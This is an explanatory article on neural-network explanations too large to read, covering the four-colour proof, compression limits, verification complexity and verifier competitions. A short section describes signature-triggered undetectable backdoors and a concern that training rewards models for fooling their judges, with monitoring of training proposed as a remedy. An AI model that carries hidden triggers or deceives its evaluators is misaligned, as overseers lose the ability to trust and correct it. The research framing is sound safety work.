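# Correct explanations of neural networks that are too large for humans to check, and how to compress them

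## What it means for an explanation to be correct but unreadable

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the program does well on examples. A large language model has billions of them. The trained network often works, but nobody can tell from the weights why it works or when it will fail, so researchers look for explanations. An explanation here is an account of why a network has a stated property, written in words, mathematics or a formal language. The property might be that the network reads handwritten digits correctly 98 percent of the time, or that it never approves a certain kind of payment.

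Some of these explanations may be correct but far too long for anyone to read. Their value then depends on what people can do with them besides reading them. Mathematicians have argued about the same question since 1976, over the computer proof of the four colour theorem for maps. Their argument is a good place to start after we describe the parts of a network.

### What a network computes

A simple network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Without the kink at zero, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single round of multiplying and adding.

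Here is a network with three ReLUs and two inputs, x and y:

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y)

The last two terms sum to y, whatever its sign. The first term is x − y when x is larger and zero otherwise. So the output is x when x is larger and y otherwise, which means the network computes the maximum of its inputs. These three sentences explain the network completely, for infinitely many inputs. Testing can cover only finitely many, and someone who tested only positive values of y would never see the third unit switch on.

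Language models are transformers, networks that also use attention. Text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. An attention head computes three more vectors from each of these: a query, a key and a value. For each token, it multiplies the token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones to get a score for each. It then turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one and uses them as weights to average the values. Attention thus carries information from one place in the text to another. The weights depend on the text, which makes attention harder to analyse than a plain layer, where the multipliers stay fixed.

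Most properties of interest concern many inputs at once, so one has to say which inputs count and how often each occurs. That is the input distribution, D. Accuracy is then an average over D: score 1 for each input the network M gets right and 0 for each it gets wrong, and take the expected score,

accuracy = E over x drawn from D of [1 if M(x) is right, 0 if not].

For any network with finitely many possible inputs, we could explain its accuracy indisputably by listing every input, working through the arithmetic for each, and counting the correct outputs. Anyone could check any one line of the list. But if the inputs are strings of 100 bits, the list has 2^100 entries, and a machine that handled a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to write it.

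### The four-colour theorem

Anyone who reads the explanation of the three-ReLU network can check and understand it at the same time. Other explanations can be true even if nobody can confirm them. People can also confirm that an explanation is true without understanding it, or feel that they understand one that is false.

Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was readable but wrong. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border differ. Kempe's proof was short and clever, and Appel and Haken, who later proved the theorem, note that it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error.

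Kempe's plan was sound, though, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken followed it. If some map needs five colours, there must be a smallest such map. An arrangement of countries is reducible if its presence in that smallest map would let one build a still smaller map that also needs five colours, which is a contradiction. A list of arrangements is unavoidable if every map of a suitable kind contains at least one of them. An unavoidable list made up entirely of reducible arrangements therefore proves the theorem. Kempe's list had four entries, a country with two, three, four or five neighbours, and only his argument for the five-neighbour case failed.

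To show that a list is unavoidable, Appel and Haken used a bookkeeping method that goes back to Heinrich Heesch. Kempe had already dealt with countries that have fewer than five neighbours, so only maps where every country has at least five remain. Each country with k neighbours gets a charge of 6 − k, and the charges on the whole map always add up to 12. Each five-neighbour country then gives 1/5 of a unit to every neighbour that itself has seven or more neighbours. The total hasn't changed, so some country must still be positive. A five-neighbour country stays positive only if it touches a country with five or six neighbours. A seven-neighbour country starts at −1 and becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbours are five-neighbour countries, in which case two of those touch each other. A country with eight neighbours starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, so it stays negative,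 as do countries with more neighbours. Every such map therefore contains a five-neighbour country that touches a country with five or six neighbours.

A patient reader can follow that argument and understand why the list is unavoidable, but neither arrangement on it is reducible. To get an unavoidable list containing only reducible arrangements, Appel and Haken changed their charge-moving rules about 500 times and went through about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand. The final proof needed 1,482 reducible arrangements.

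Showing that an arrangement is reducible means going through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. The number of colourings roughly triples with each country added to the ring, and a ring of 14 has about 20 million cases. Appel and Haken used 1,200 hours on three computers. They wrote that a person could check the charge-moving part in a couple of months but could not realistically check the reductions. The journal's referees checked those by running a separate program. Appel and Haken also allowed that nobody may ever know whether there is a proof that a human mind can fully comprehend.

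In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments*. A proof is supposed to be convincing and expressible in a formal system, and a human reader must be able to survey it. Nobody could survey this proof's reductions in a lifetime. Confidence in them rested on confidence in computers, which comes from experience, so the theorem was known partly by experiment.

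Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the verification of a proof. A hard argument by a good mathematician does not become a different kind of thing because one person cannot follow it, or because nobody can. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected that long calculation by hand is also a fallible physical process. Appel similarly recalled an early talk on the proof where the people over forty would not believe a computer and the people under forty would not believe 700 pages of hand calculation.

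Teller seems right about truth, but Tymoczko's worry still applies to confirmation. Secco and Pereira observe that this worry covers two different complaints, because "survey" has two senses. They separate these using O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the ability to verify the steps one by one, and global surveyability, the ability to grasp why those steps are enough. A machine can do the local checking, but making it faster doesn't settle whether anybody grasps why the steps are enough.

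Georges Gonthier dealt with the local part by using Coq, a system in which one writes a proof in a formal language and a separate program checks every inference. He points out in *Formal Proof* that running the same code again is weak evidence, because errors usually come from the programmer, and a mistake in the program recurs on every run. He started from a shorter 1995 proof by Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas, which has 633 arrangements. In 2000 he formally proved part of its code correct, but then had to establish whether his formal statement of "correct" was the right one. The only way to be sure was to formalise the entire theorem, which took until 2005.

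To handle the 20-million-case checks, Gonthier wrote a program that tests an arrangement for reducibility and proved once that whenever the program returns "true", the arrangement is reducible. The proof for any particular arrangement then takes only a few lines, which cite this general result and run the program. A person can study the general result and leave the cases to the machine. Much of the work on networks has the same structure.

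The machine-checked proof brought some understanding. Gonthier reports that having to spell out every step turned up new and rather elegant mathematics, including what seems to be a new way of defining when a map is flat. But formalising the argument did not shorten the list of 633 arrangements, and no one has explained why the theorem is true without relying on a long list. About two decades after Appel and Haken, Robin Thomas, one of the four people behind the 1995 proof, wrote that the result was "not yet fully understood" (*An update on the Four-Color Theorem*).

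The gap has since become much wider. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, another formal proof language. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct within a day, but no human has read it through. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

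Even a short, correct argument can be hard to understand. The Jacobian conjecture held that a polynomial map that can be undone near every point can be undone as a whole. In 2026 an AI model found a counterexample that fits in three lines. Checking it requires only computing a determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and confirming that the map sends three different points to the same point. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, calls the verification extremely quick but says the result looks like "a massive miracle", because well over a thousand coefficients cancel for no visible reason. The geometric explanation came afterwards.

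### The same gap in neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, expects explanations of networks to be unreadable. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation of a network is written in some formal language, and it "could be as large as the neural net itself" and perhaps just as incomprehensible to a person. ARC wants an algorithm, rather than people, to take the explanation as input and work out what the network does on average. ARC contrasts this full, algorithmic understanding with the partial, human understanding that almost all other interpretability research aims for.

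This is an expectation, and nobody has shown that large trained networks have no short explanations. But some of the readable explanations produced so far have looked convincing and been flawed, as Kempe's proof was. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse engineer a trained network's weights and activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs) into an algorithm. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and each produced a seemingly valid explanation of the same model. The two mechanisms contradict each other, so at least one of the explanations must be wrong. The paper also cites other work in which plausible explanations turned out to be incomplete, or to correspond to nothing inside the model.

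An unreadable but confirmed explanation would still be useful to someone deciding whether to put a network in charge of a braking system, because that person wants a true answer they can rely on rather than insight. One might object that an explanation no one understands isn't an explanation at all. Philosophers have raised much the same objection to the Riemann proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) hold in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be worth something as knowledge. These philosophers have a strong case in mathematics, since much of what mathematicians wanted from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was its ideas.

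Someone has to write the specification, the exact statement to be proved or estimated about the network, and Gonthier ran into this problem in 2000. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before the proof appeared, but no one has a comparable statement of "this model does not deceive its users". A person who understood an explanation might notice that it established the wrong property. A checking program can't detect this error because it only compares the argument with the statement it was given.

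### Three things to shrink

If the full explanation is too big, one can try to shrink the explanation, the work of checking it, or the part of the process that people have to take on trust. Shrinking one doesn't necessarily shrink the others. The 1995 proof shortened the explanation by cutting the number of arrangements from 1,482 to 633. Gonthier shortened the written proof further by using only a few lines per arrangement, but the computer still goes through the 20 million cases.

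The part of a proof system that people must trust can be small even when the proofs it checks are enormous. Formal proof systems put all the rules of inference in a small core, the kernel, so that mistakes elsewhere do no harm. According to *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof*, the kernel of one such system, HOL Light, has fewer than 500 lines, which is few enough to check by hand. A small checker can then check very large proofs, including a 200-terabyte one from 2016. Small checkers can still have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, once AI models became good at finding them. The remedy was to run several independent checkers and to write checkers with proofs of their own soundness.

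The methods for networks fall into three overlapping groups. Accounts of single decisions, heuristic explanations (which assume no structure beyond what someone has pointed out) and plain-language descriptions tested by experiment aim for a shorter explanation, but their guarantees are narrower or weaker. Compact proofs, which use knowledge of a network's inner workings to avoid trying every input, reduce the work of checking, as do schemes in which a weak checker asks a powerful prover random questions. ARC's estimation methods also belong in this second group, because they let the explanation stay long and aim to make the algorithm that reads it fast. Certificates, which are records that let a simple program confirm a complicated program's answer, reduce what has to be trusted.

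## How far a correct explanation can be shortened in theory

Some explanations can't get any shorter. A counting argument that assumes nothing about neural networks already shows this.

### Counting descriptions

There are 2^n strings of n bits. A compression method has to give different strings different descriptions, or nobody could recover the originals. There are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1 descriptions shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k can shrink by more than k bits. For k = 10, that is fewer than one in 1,024. This limit holds for every possible method, and it applies to a network's weights because a computer stores them as a string of bits.

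The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x on some fixed general-purpose computer. Switching to another computer changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that simulates one computer on the other. A string of a million zeros has a tiny K, while a record of a million coin flips almost always has a K close to a million bits.

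No program can compute the complexity K of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. That string would then have a short program, which contradicts its high complexity. We can therefore find a shorter description of a string, but we have no general way to confirm that it is the shortest.

Suppose a network has memorised a million random seven-digit phone numbers. Each number contains log2(10^7), or about 23.3, bits. Anyone who could work out the network's answers from an explanation could also recover the phone numbers, so the explanation must hold about 23 million bits, or nearly 3 megabytes. The explanation must still be long if we tolerate some errors. If a network has memorised m coin flips and gets 90 percent of them right, a reader could rebuild the flips from the explanation plus a list of the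 mistakes. That list takes about 0.47m bits, so the explanation must hold at least 0.53m bits.

This bound applies only to explanations that reproduce the individual answers. The explanation "The network looks up the name in a table and reads out the entry" describes the mechanism without containing any phone numbers. A second measure, sophistication, counts the structure in a string x but not its random details. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, defines it informally in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* as the length of the shortest program that specifies a set containing x, where the bits needed to pick x out of the set look random. A string of coin flips has high complexity but hardly any sophistication, because "it's random" covers everything important about it. Nobody knows how much of a large language model consists of stored entries, as in the table, and how much consists of mechanism.

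A network with an unlikely property can also be described in fewer bits than its weights take up. Suppose only one in 2^k settings of its n bits of weights has the property. If those settings are listed in order, the network's place on the list takes n − k bits to write down. That place and a statement of the property identify the network, so the description is shorter than the weights if the property can be stated in fewer than k bits. But decoding it means going through all 2^n settings.

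AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, has a more natural short description. Winer points out that the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network. But a reader can only use this description by repeating the training, which reproduces the weights without explaining why the network plays well. Winer suggests that a useful account might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run, but calls these ideas half-baked.

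### Finding a fault and proving there is none

Describing a network briefly is different from proving something about it. For example, a specification might require a network's output to stay above zero for all inputs in some range. A single input that violates the specification is enough to disprove it, but if the specification is true, there is no comparable input that proves it.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network violate its specification is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean polynomial, or growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it.

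A list of which ReLUs are on at a bad input is enough to prove that a network is faulty. With those on/off states fixed, the network only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds, so standard methods can quickly find a bad input that matches the list.

To see why the problem is hard, translate 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT formula has yes/no variables grouped into clauses of three, such as (a or b or not c), and the task is to find values that make every clause true. Build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and let its output be the sum of these terms:

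for each clause: ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

for each variable: a − ReLU(2a − 1)

The variable term is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. The clause term is then zero unless all three parts of the clause are false. Neither term is ever negative, so the output is zero exactly where the formula has a solution. The specification "the output is always above zero" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution. One layer of ReLUs is enough for this, so considering only shallow networks doesn't help.

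If every safe ReLU network had a short certificate of its safety, then by the same translation, every formula without a solution would have a short certificate that it has none. NP would then equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof that they differ would also settle whether P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, equals NP.

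Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that whether P equals NP was still an open question on 28 November 2026, and that most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. If P did equal NP, every safe network would have a short certificate and a computer could find it in polynomial time, though not necessarily fast enough to be useful. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, noted that P ≠ NP was not among the 372 results OpenAI released in October. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that this means no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave open whether NP equals coNP.

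The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common belief about NP-complete problems, held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows like 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, with a proof formalised in Lean. When a formula has no solution, the record of the algorithm's run proves this, so such proofs can now be somewhat shorter than exponential, though still far longer than polynomial. OpenAI's version, at least, has no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possible solution on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could hold a larger input.

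These results concern the hardest network of each size. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, isn't designed to encode awkward logic formulas, so trained networks may be much easier cases. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, observes that current tools often solve or closely approximate practical cases of NP-complete problems, and recommends treating NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches. Automated solvers for networks also rely on practical cases being easier than the worst case. The theory doesn't settle whether this will remain true for larger models.

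### The language of the proof

Whether a short proof exists also depends on what the proof's language can express. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which is obvious to anyone who can count: n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes.

Resolution is a language with one rule: from "A or x" and "B or not x", conclude "A or B". To prove that the pigeons can't fit, one writes the assumption that they do as a list of clauses and applies the rule until a contradiction appears. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every such proof is exponentially long. A line in resolution can state only that at least one item on a list is true, such as "pigeon 3 is in hole 5 or pigeon 4 is not in hole 2", so no line can state how many pigeons there are. The proof has to deal with a huge number of arrangements in which all but one of the pigeons have their own holes, and each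 line deals with only a small share of them.

Stephen Cook had already found a way around this in 1976 by letting the proof introduce names for new combinations. His proof assumes that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes, one in each, and then removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the one the last pigeon left. Now n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes. Repeating this step eventually forces two pigeons into one hole, which is a contradiction. Each round needs new names, but the proof's total length is polynomial in n. In 1987 Sam Buss found polynomial-length proofs in ordinary textbook logic, without such abbreviations, by writing formulas that count the pigeons.

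Cook and Robert Reckhow proved that some proof language has short proofs of every truth of propositional logic exactly when NP equals coNP. One could therefore try to separate the classes by showing that stronger and stronger languages each lack short proofs of some of these truths, but so far this has worked only for weak languages. According to Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), the question is still open even for a language of shallowly nested formulas that can count remainders on division by a prime. For the languages mathematicians use, nobody can show that any family of propositional truths lacks short proofs.

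A proof about a network can also be enormous because it lacks a concept that would shorten it. For example, ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) equals y. A network with 50 such pairs, each fed by its own input, has 2^50 patterns of units switched on and off, about a million billion. Checking them one by one is infeasible, but a proof that uses the identity can replace each pair with y and needs no cases. Reverse engineering the network is one way to look for such a concept.

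### The smallest circuit

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually aim for less than a proof. They look for a circuit, a part of the network said to carry out a behaviour, and smaller circuits leave less to explain. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard it is to find small circuits in networks made only of plain layers. A set of neurons is a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output on its own as the whole network does.

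Deciding whether a network has a circuit below a given size for one particular input is NP-complete. Checking a candidate circuit takes only one run, but there are too many candidates to try them all. A network of 1,000 neurons has more than 10^41 subsets of 20 neurons.

The problem is even harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Just checking one candidate then means proving that no input makes its output differ from the network's, which is again a coNP question. This version of the problem is complete for Σp2, a complexity class above NP. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap in difficulty partly explains "interpretability illusions", which are circuits that match a model on the test data but not on other inputs.

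Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if its weights or its number of inputs and outputs are limited. On standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest, in percentage terms, as the user likes. This is true even if the algorithm is allowed to fail occasionally.

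Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a weaker goal, and an easy one. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. For a single input, one can be found by removing neurons one at a time in any order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so at some step the output must change from right to wrong. The circuit just before that step works, and the neuron removed next is essential to it, though every other neuron in the circuit may be useless.

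A well-known automated method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues also tries removing components one at a time, and leaves out those whose removal does little damage. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones, which would explain why published circuits contain surplus parts and why results vary with the task and settings. They grant that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easy, but say the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is indirect. It is mostly that existing search methods do badly, and a better method might do well on the same networks.

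Listing circuits to find the smallest soon becomes unmanageable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) partly addresses this by also using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose joint removal leaves no working circuit. Every working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so the smallest selection that includes a member of every blocking set found so far can't be larger than the smallest circuit. An algorithm can compare the size of this selection with that of the smallest circuit it has found to tell how much smaller a circuit might be.

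### Weights that hide their workings

A short explanation may exist and still be impossible to find from the weights. Cryptographers study an extreme form of this called indistinguishability obfuscation, in which an obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is unreadable. The obfuscator must ensure that if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no polynomial-time observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart, except by a negligible margin over guessing. Winer reports that most cryptographers believe such obfuscators exist.

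Networks can imitate logic gates, so someone could store an obfuscated program as weights. Suppose two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, but one uses a neat algorithm and the other uses a clumsy one plus padding. After obfuscation, no efficient method can tell which program was used. An efficient method that reliably recovered the original algorithm would therefore break the obfuscation.

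Yet the original program and the obfuscator's random seed are together a good explanation of the weights, because anyone who has both can rerun the obfuscator and compare the result with the weights bit by bit. Someone who has only the weights could not explain the network at all, even though the person who built it could do so in an afternoon.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, describes how a dishonest trainer can make a model change its answer only when the input carries a valid digital signature. An outsider who can only query the model and doesn't have the secret key cannot feasibly find an input that triggers the change.

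Ordinary training doesn't run an obfuscator, and nobody has shown that gradient descent produces anything comparable by itself. ARC still worries about the worst case because training rewards a model for looking good to the people who judge it, which Winer thinks may well include fooling them.

Winer proposes monitoring training instead of starting from the finished weights. Training changes a network gradually, so a monitor could record each piece of structure as it forms and pass it to the algorithm that estimates the network's behaviour. If a Go-playing network learned which moves to consider in a certain kind of position, the monitor would add that rule of thumb to the record. Winer thinks cryptography makes it infeasible to extract all such facts from the finished model, but that extracting them during training is probably possible. The record would serve the same purpose as the original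 program and the seed. ARC expects such structure to exist because of its no-coincidence principle, the idea that behaviour too unlikely to be chance has a structural reason.

The proposal can't help someone who has only downloaded a model. It also assumes that structure is recognisable while it forms, but a mechanism might build up over millions of small updates, none of which means anything by itself. ARC has no demonstration that addresses this concern. Winer writes that ARC lacks "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a major warning sign.

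## Proving properties of small networks with automated solvers

Researchers can prove some properties of a network without first finding any structure in its weights. They use a verifier, a program that decides whether a network meets a given specification. Because the problem is NP-complete, no known verifier is fast on every network, but current tools are often fast enough on small ones.

### Bounds and cases

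A specification for a verifier usually consists of a range of allowed inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an allowed input whose output breaks the condition. It often starts with a quick search that repeatedly adjusts an input to bring the output closer to breaking the condition. If the search finds no counterexample, the verifier still has to prove that none exists.

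The simplest way to bound a network's outputs is to compute a range for each unit, one layer at a time. Suppose each input to a unit lies between a known minimum and maximum. The unit's weighted sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its minimum and every input with a negative weight is at its maximum, and largest when these are reversed. ReLU then turns a range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Repeating this for each layer gives a range that contains every possible output.

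Interval bounds can be correct but too loose to prove a true specification. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, meets the specification that its output never exceeds 1. Each ReLU receives a number between −1 and 1 and outputs one between 0 and 1, so the interval for their sum is [0, 2]. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the interval calculation doesn't account for both ReLUs depending on the same x.

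Splitting on the sign of x fixes this. If x is zero or more, the second unit is off and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit is off and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. There are no other cases, so the specification holds.

A verifier can also keep track of how each unit depends on x. When the incoming number z ranges from l to u and l < 0 < u, the graph of ReLU lies below the straight line that joins its two ends:

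ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In this example, that gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The right-hand sides add up to 1, so linear bounds prove the specification without splitting.

Linear bounds aren't always this tight. The three-ReLU network that computes a maximum, ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y), never outputs more than 1 when both inputs are between −1 and 1. Intervals give a bound of 3, and linear bounds give (x − y + 2)/2 + (y + 1)/2 = (x + 3)/2, which can be as large as 2. Proving the bound of 1 requires splitting on the signs of y and x − y. In each of the four cases, the output is either x or y, and so at most 1.

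A ReLU is undecided if its input range includes both negative and positive numbers. Verifiers may have to split each undecided ReLU into two cases, so n of them can lead to 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for n = 300. Verifiers avoid most of these cases by recomputing the bounds after every split and dropping a case as soon as its bounds are tight enough to prove the property, a method called branch and bound. The result is a proof by cases, like the reductions in Appel and Haken's proof, and it can be just as unreadable.

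### From aircraft networks to a yearly competition

Guy Katz and colleagues, who proved the NP-completeness result, also built *Reluplex* (2017), a solver designed to split into cases as rarely as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects these values step by step and splits into cases only when the corrections aren't enough. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), a paper that used the solver, this often allows it to disregard many of the ReLUs safely.

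Katz and colleagues tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible turn advisories. These networks were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. One specification requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when an intruding aircraft is far away and much slower. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

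Verifiers now routinely solve the same 186 queries (pairs of a network and a specification), which are part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers that began in 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query, many of them in a few seconds. The tools proved 139 of the specifications and found counterexamples to the other 47.

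The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 16 sets of queries in the main track. In 2026 the main track had 24 sets with 3,373 queries. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 queries, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

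The results of α,β-CROWN on some of the sets show how little the number of weights says about difficulty:

| Networks | Weights in each | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
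| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty of a query depends more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the number of weights. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its queries allow changes to only a few pixels. A small enough change leaves most ReLUs in the same state, so the solver has few cases to split on.

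The 94 percent depends a good deal on the choice of queries. Nearly a third of them concern the tiny sentence classifiers, but the organisers of some image sets left out every query that plain linear bounds could prove. One entrant, SuperSimple, uses only a counterexample search followed by linear bounds, with no splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner, but only 544 proofs. Counterexamples are easier to find than proofs here, as the theory suggests.

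Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen did this for classifiers of small photographs and then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. One network labels 83.5 percent of the images correctly, and for 66.0 percent the verifier proved that the label is correct and stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. The verifier reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6 percent. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, 57.2 percent of the labels were correct and 35.5 percent were provably stable. The 2026 competition included 60 queries about these networks, with the hard ones deliberately overrepresented, and the winner solved 38.

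### Transformers and language models

Attention is especially hard to bound because its multipliers change with the input. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make them easier to verify, but the winner still proved only 123 of 200 specifications. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. That result needs checking, because ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition and this set contains hardly any false specifications that could expose a mistake.

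Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that, for language models, verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". The bounds for the first layer are a little too wide, and each later layer widens them further until they are no longer useful. They therefore checked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, one layer at a time. For each layer, they bounded the difference between what GPT-2 and a more readable stand-in network compute, over a range of inputs meant to cover paraphrases of a sentence. They found a substantial gap at every layer, and it grew in the later ones.

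They propose to join such results into a proof about the whole model by showing that every possible output of each block of layers falls inside the range already checked for the next block. They have not yet achieved this. For one stand-in at layer 6, the range they could check was five times too small.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attempts to verify the whole of GPT-2's smallest version, which has 124 million weights. The aim is to prove that the model's top choice for the next token stays the same when the vectors that represent the input tokens change slightly. The method certified that the top choice stays ahead of the other 19 leading candidates in 45 of 50 cases, and ahead of every other token in the vocabulary of about 50,000 in 20 of 50.

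The permitted changes were only 3 to 7 percent of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour. No other actual text lies within that range, so each certificate covers one real input and nearby vectors that no user could type. The certificates also depend on an error estimate that Zhang and colleagues got by sampling and then doubled for safety. An automated search for counterexamples found none in 450 trials, which is good evidence but not a proof of the kind the competition requires.

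Another option is to change the model until a solver can handle it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes using a short symbolic program in place of one GPT-2 mechanism that handles quotation marks, then proving several properties of the result over 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this "does not verify unmodified GPT-2".

### What the proofs cover

Most of the image queries are local, meaning they check whether the network gives the same answer for an input x and every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. A proof of this covers infinitely many inputs, including ones that no test would try, but all are nearly identical to x. Proving it for 10,000 test images guarantees nothing about a new photograph outside the small regions around those images.

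A global specification covers all or a large part of the input space. The ACAS Xu specifications are closer to this kind, and the control-task queries in the table cover every state of the system within set limits. Both involve at most six inputs, which helps because a verifier can split the input range into boxes. Halving the range of each input makes 32 boxes for five inputs, but 2^3072 for the 3,072 colour values in a small photograph.

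Accuracy is an average over inputs, whereas a verifier of this kind checks whether a property holds for every input in a range. If a network errs on one input in a million, the claim that it is always right is false, and the verifier can return that one input as a counterexample. The counterexample refutes the claim but gives almost no information about whether the network is right 99.9999 percent of the time or half the time.

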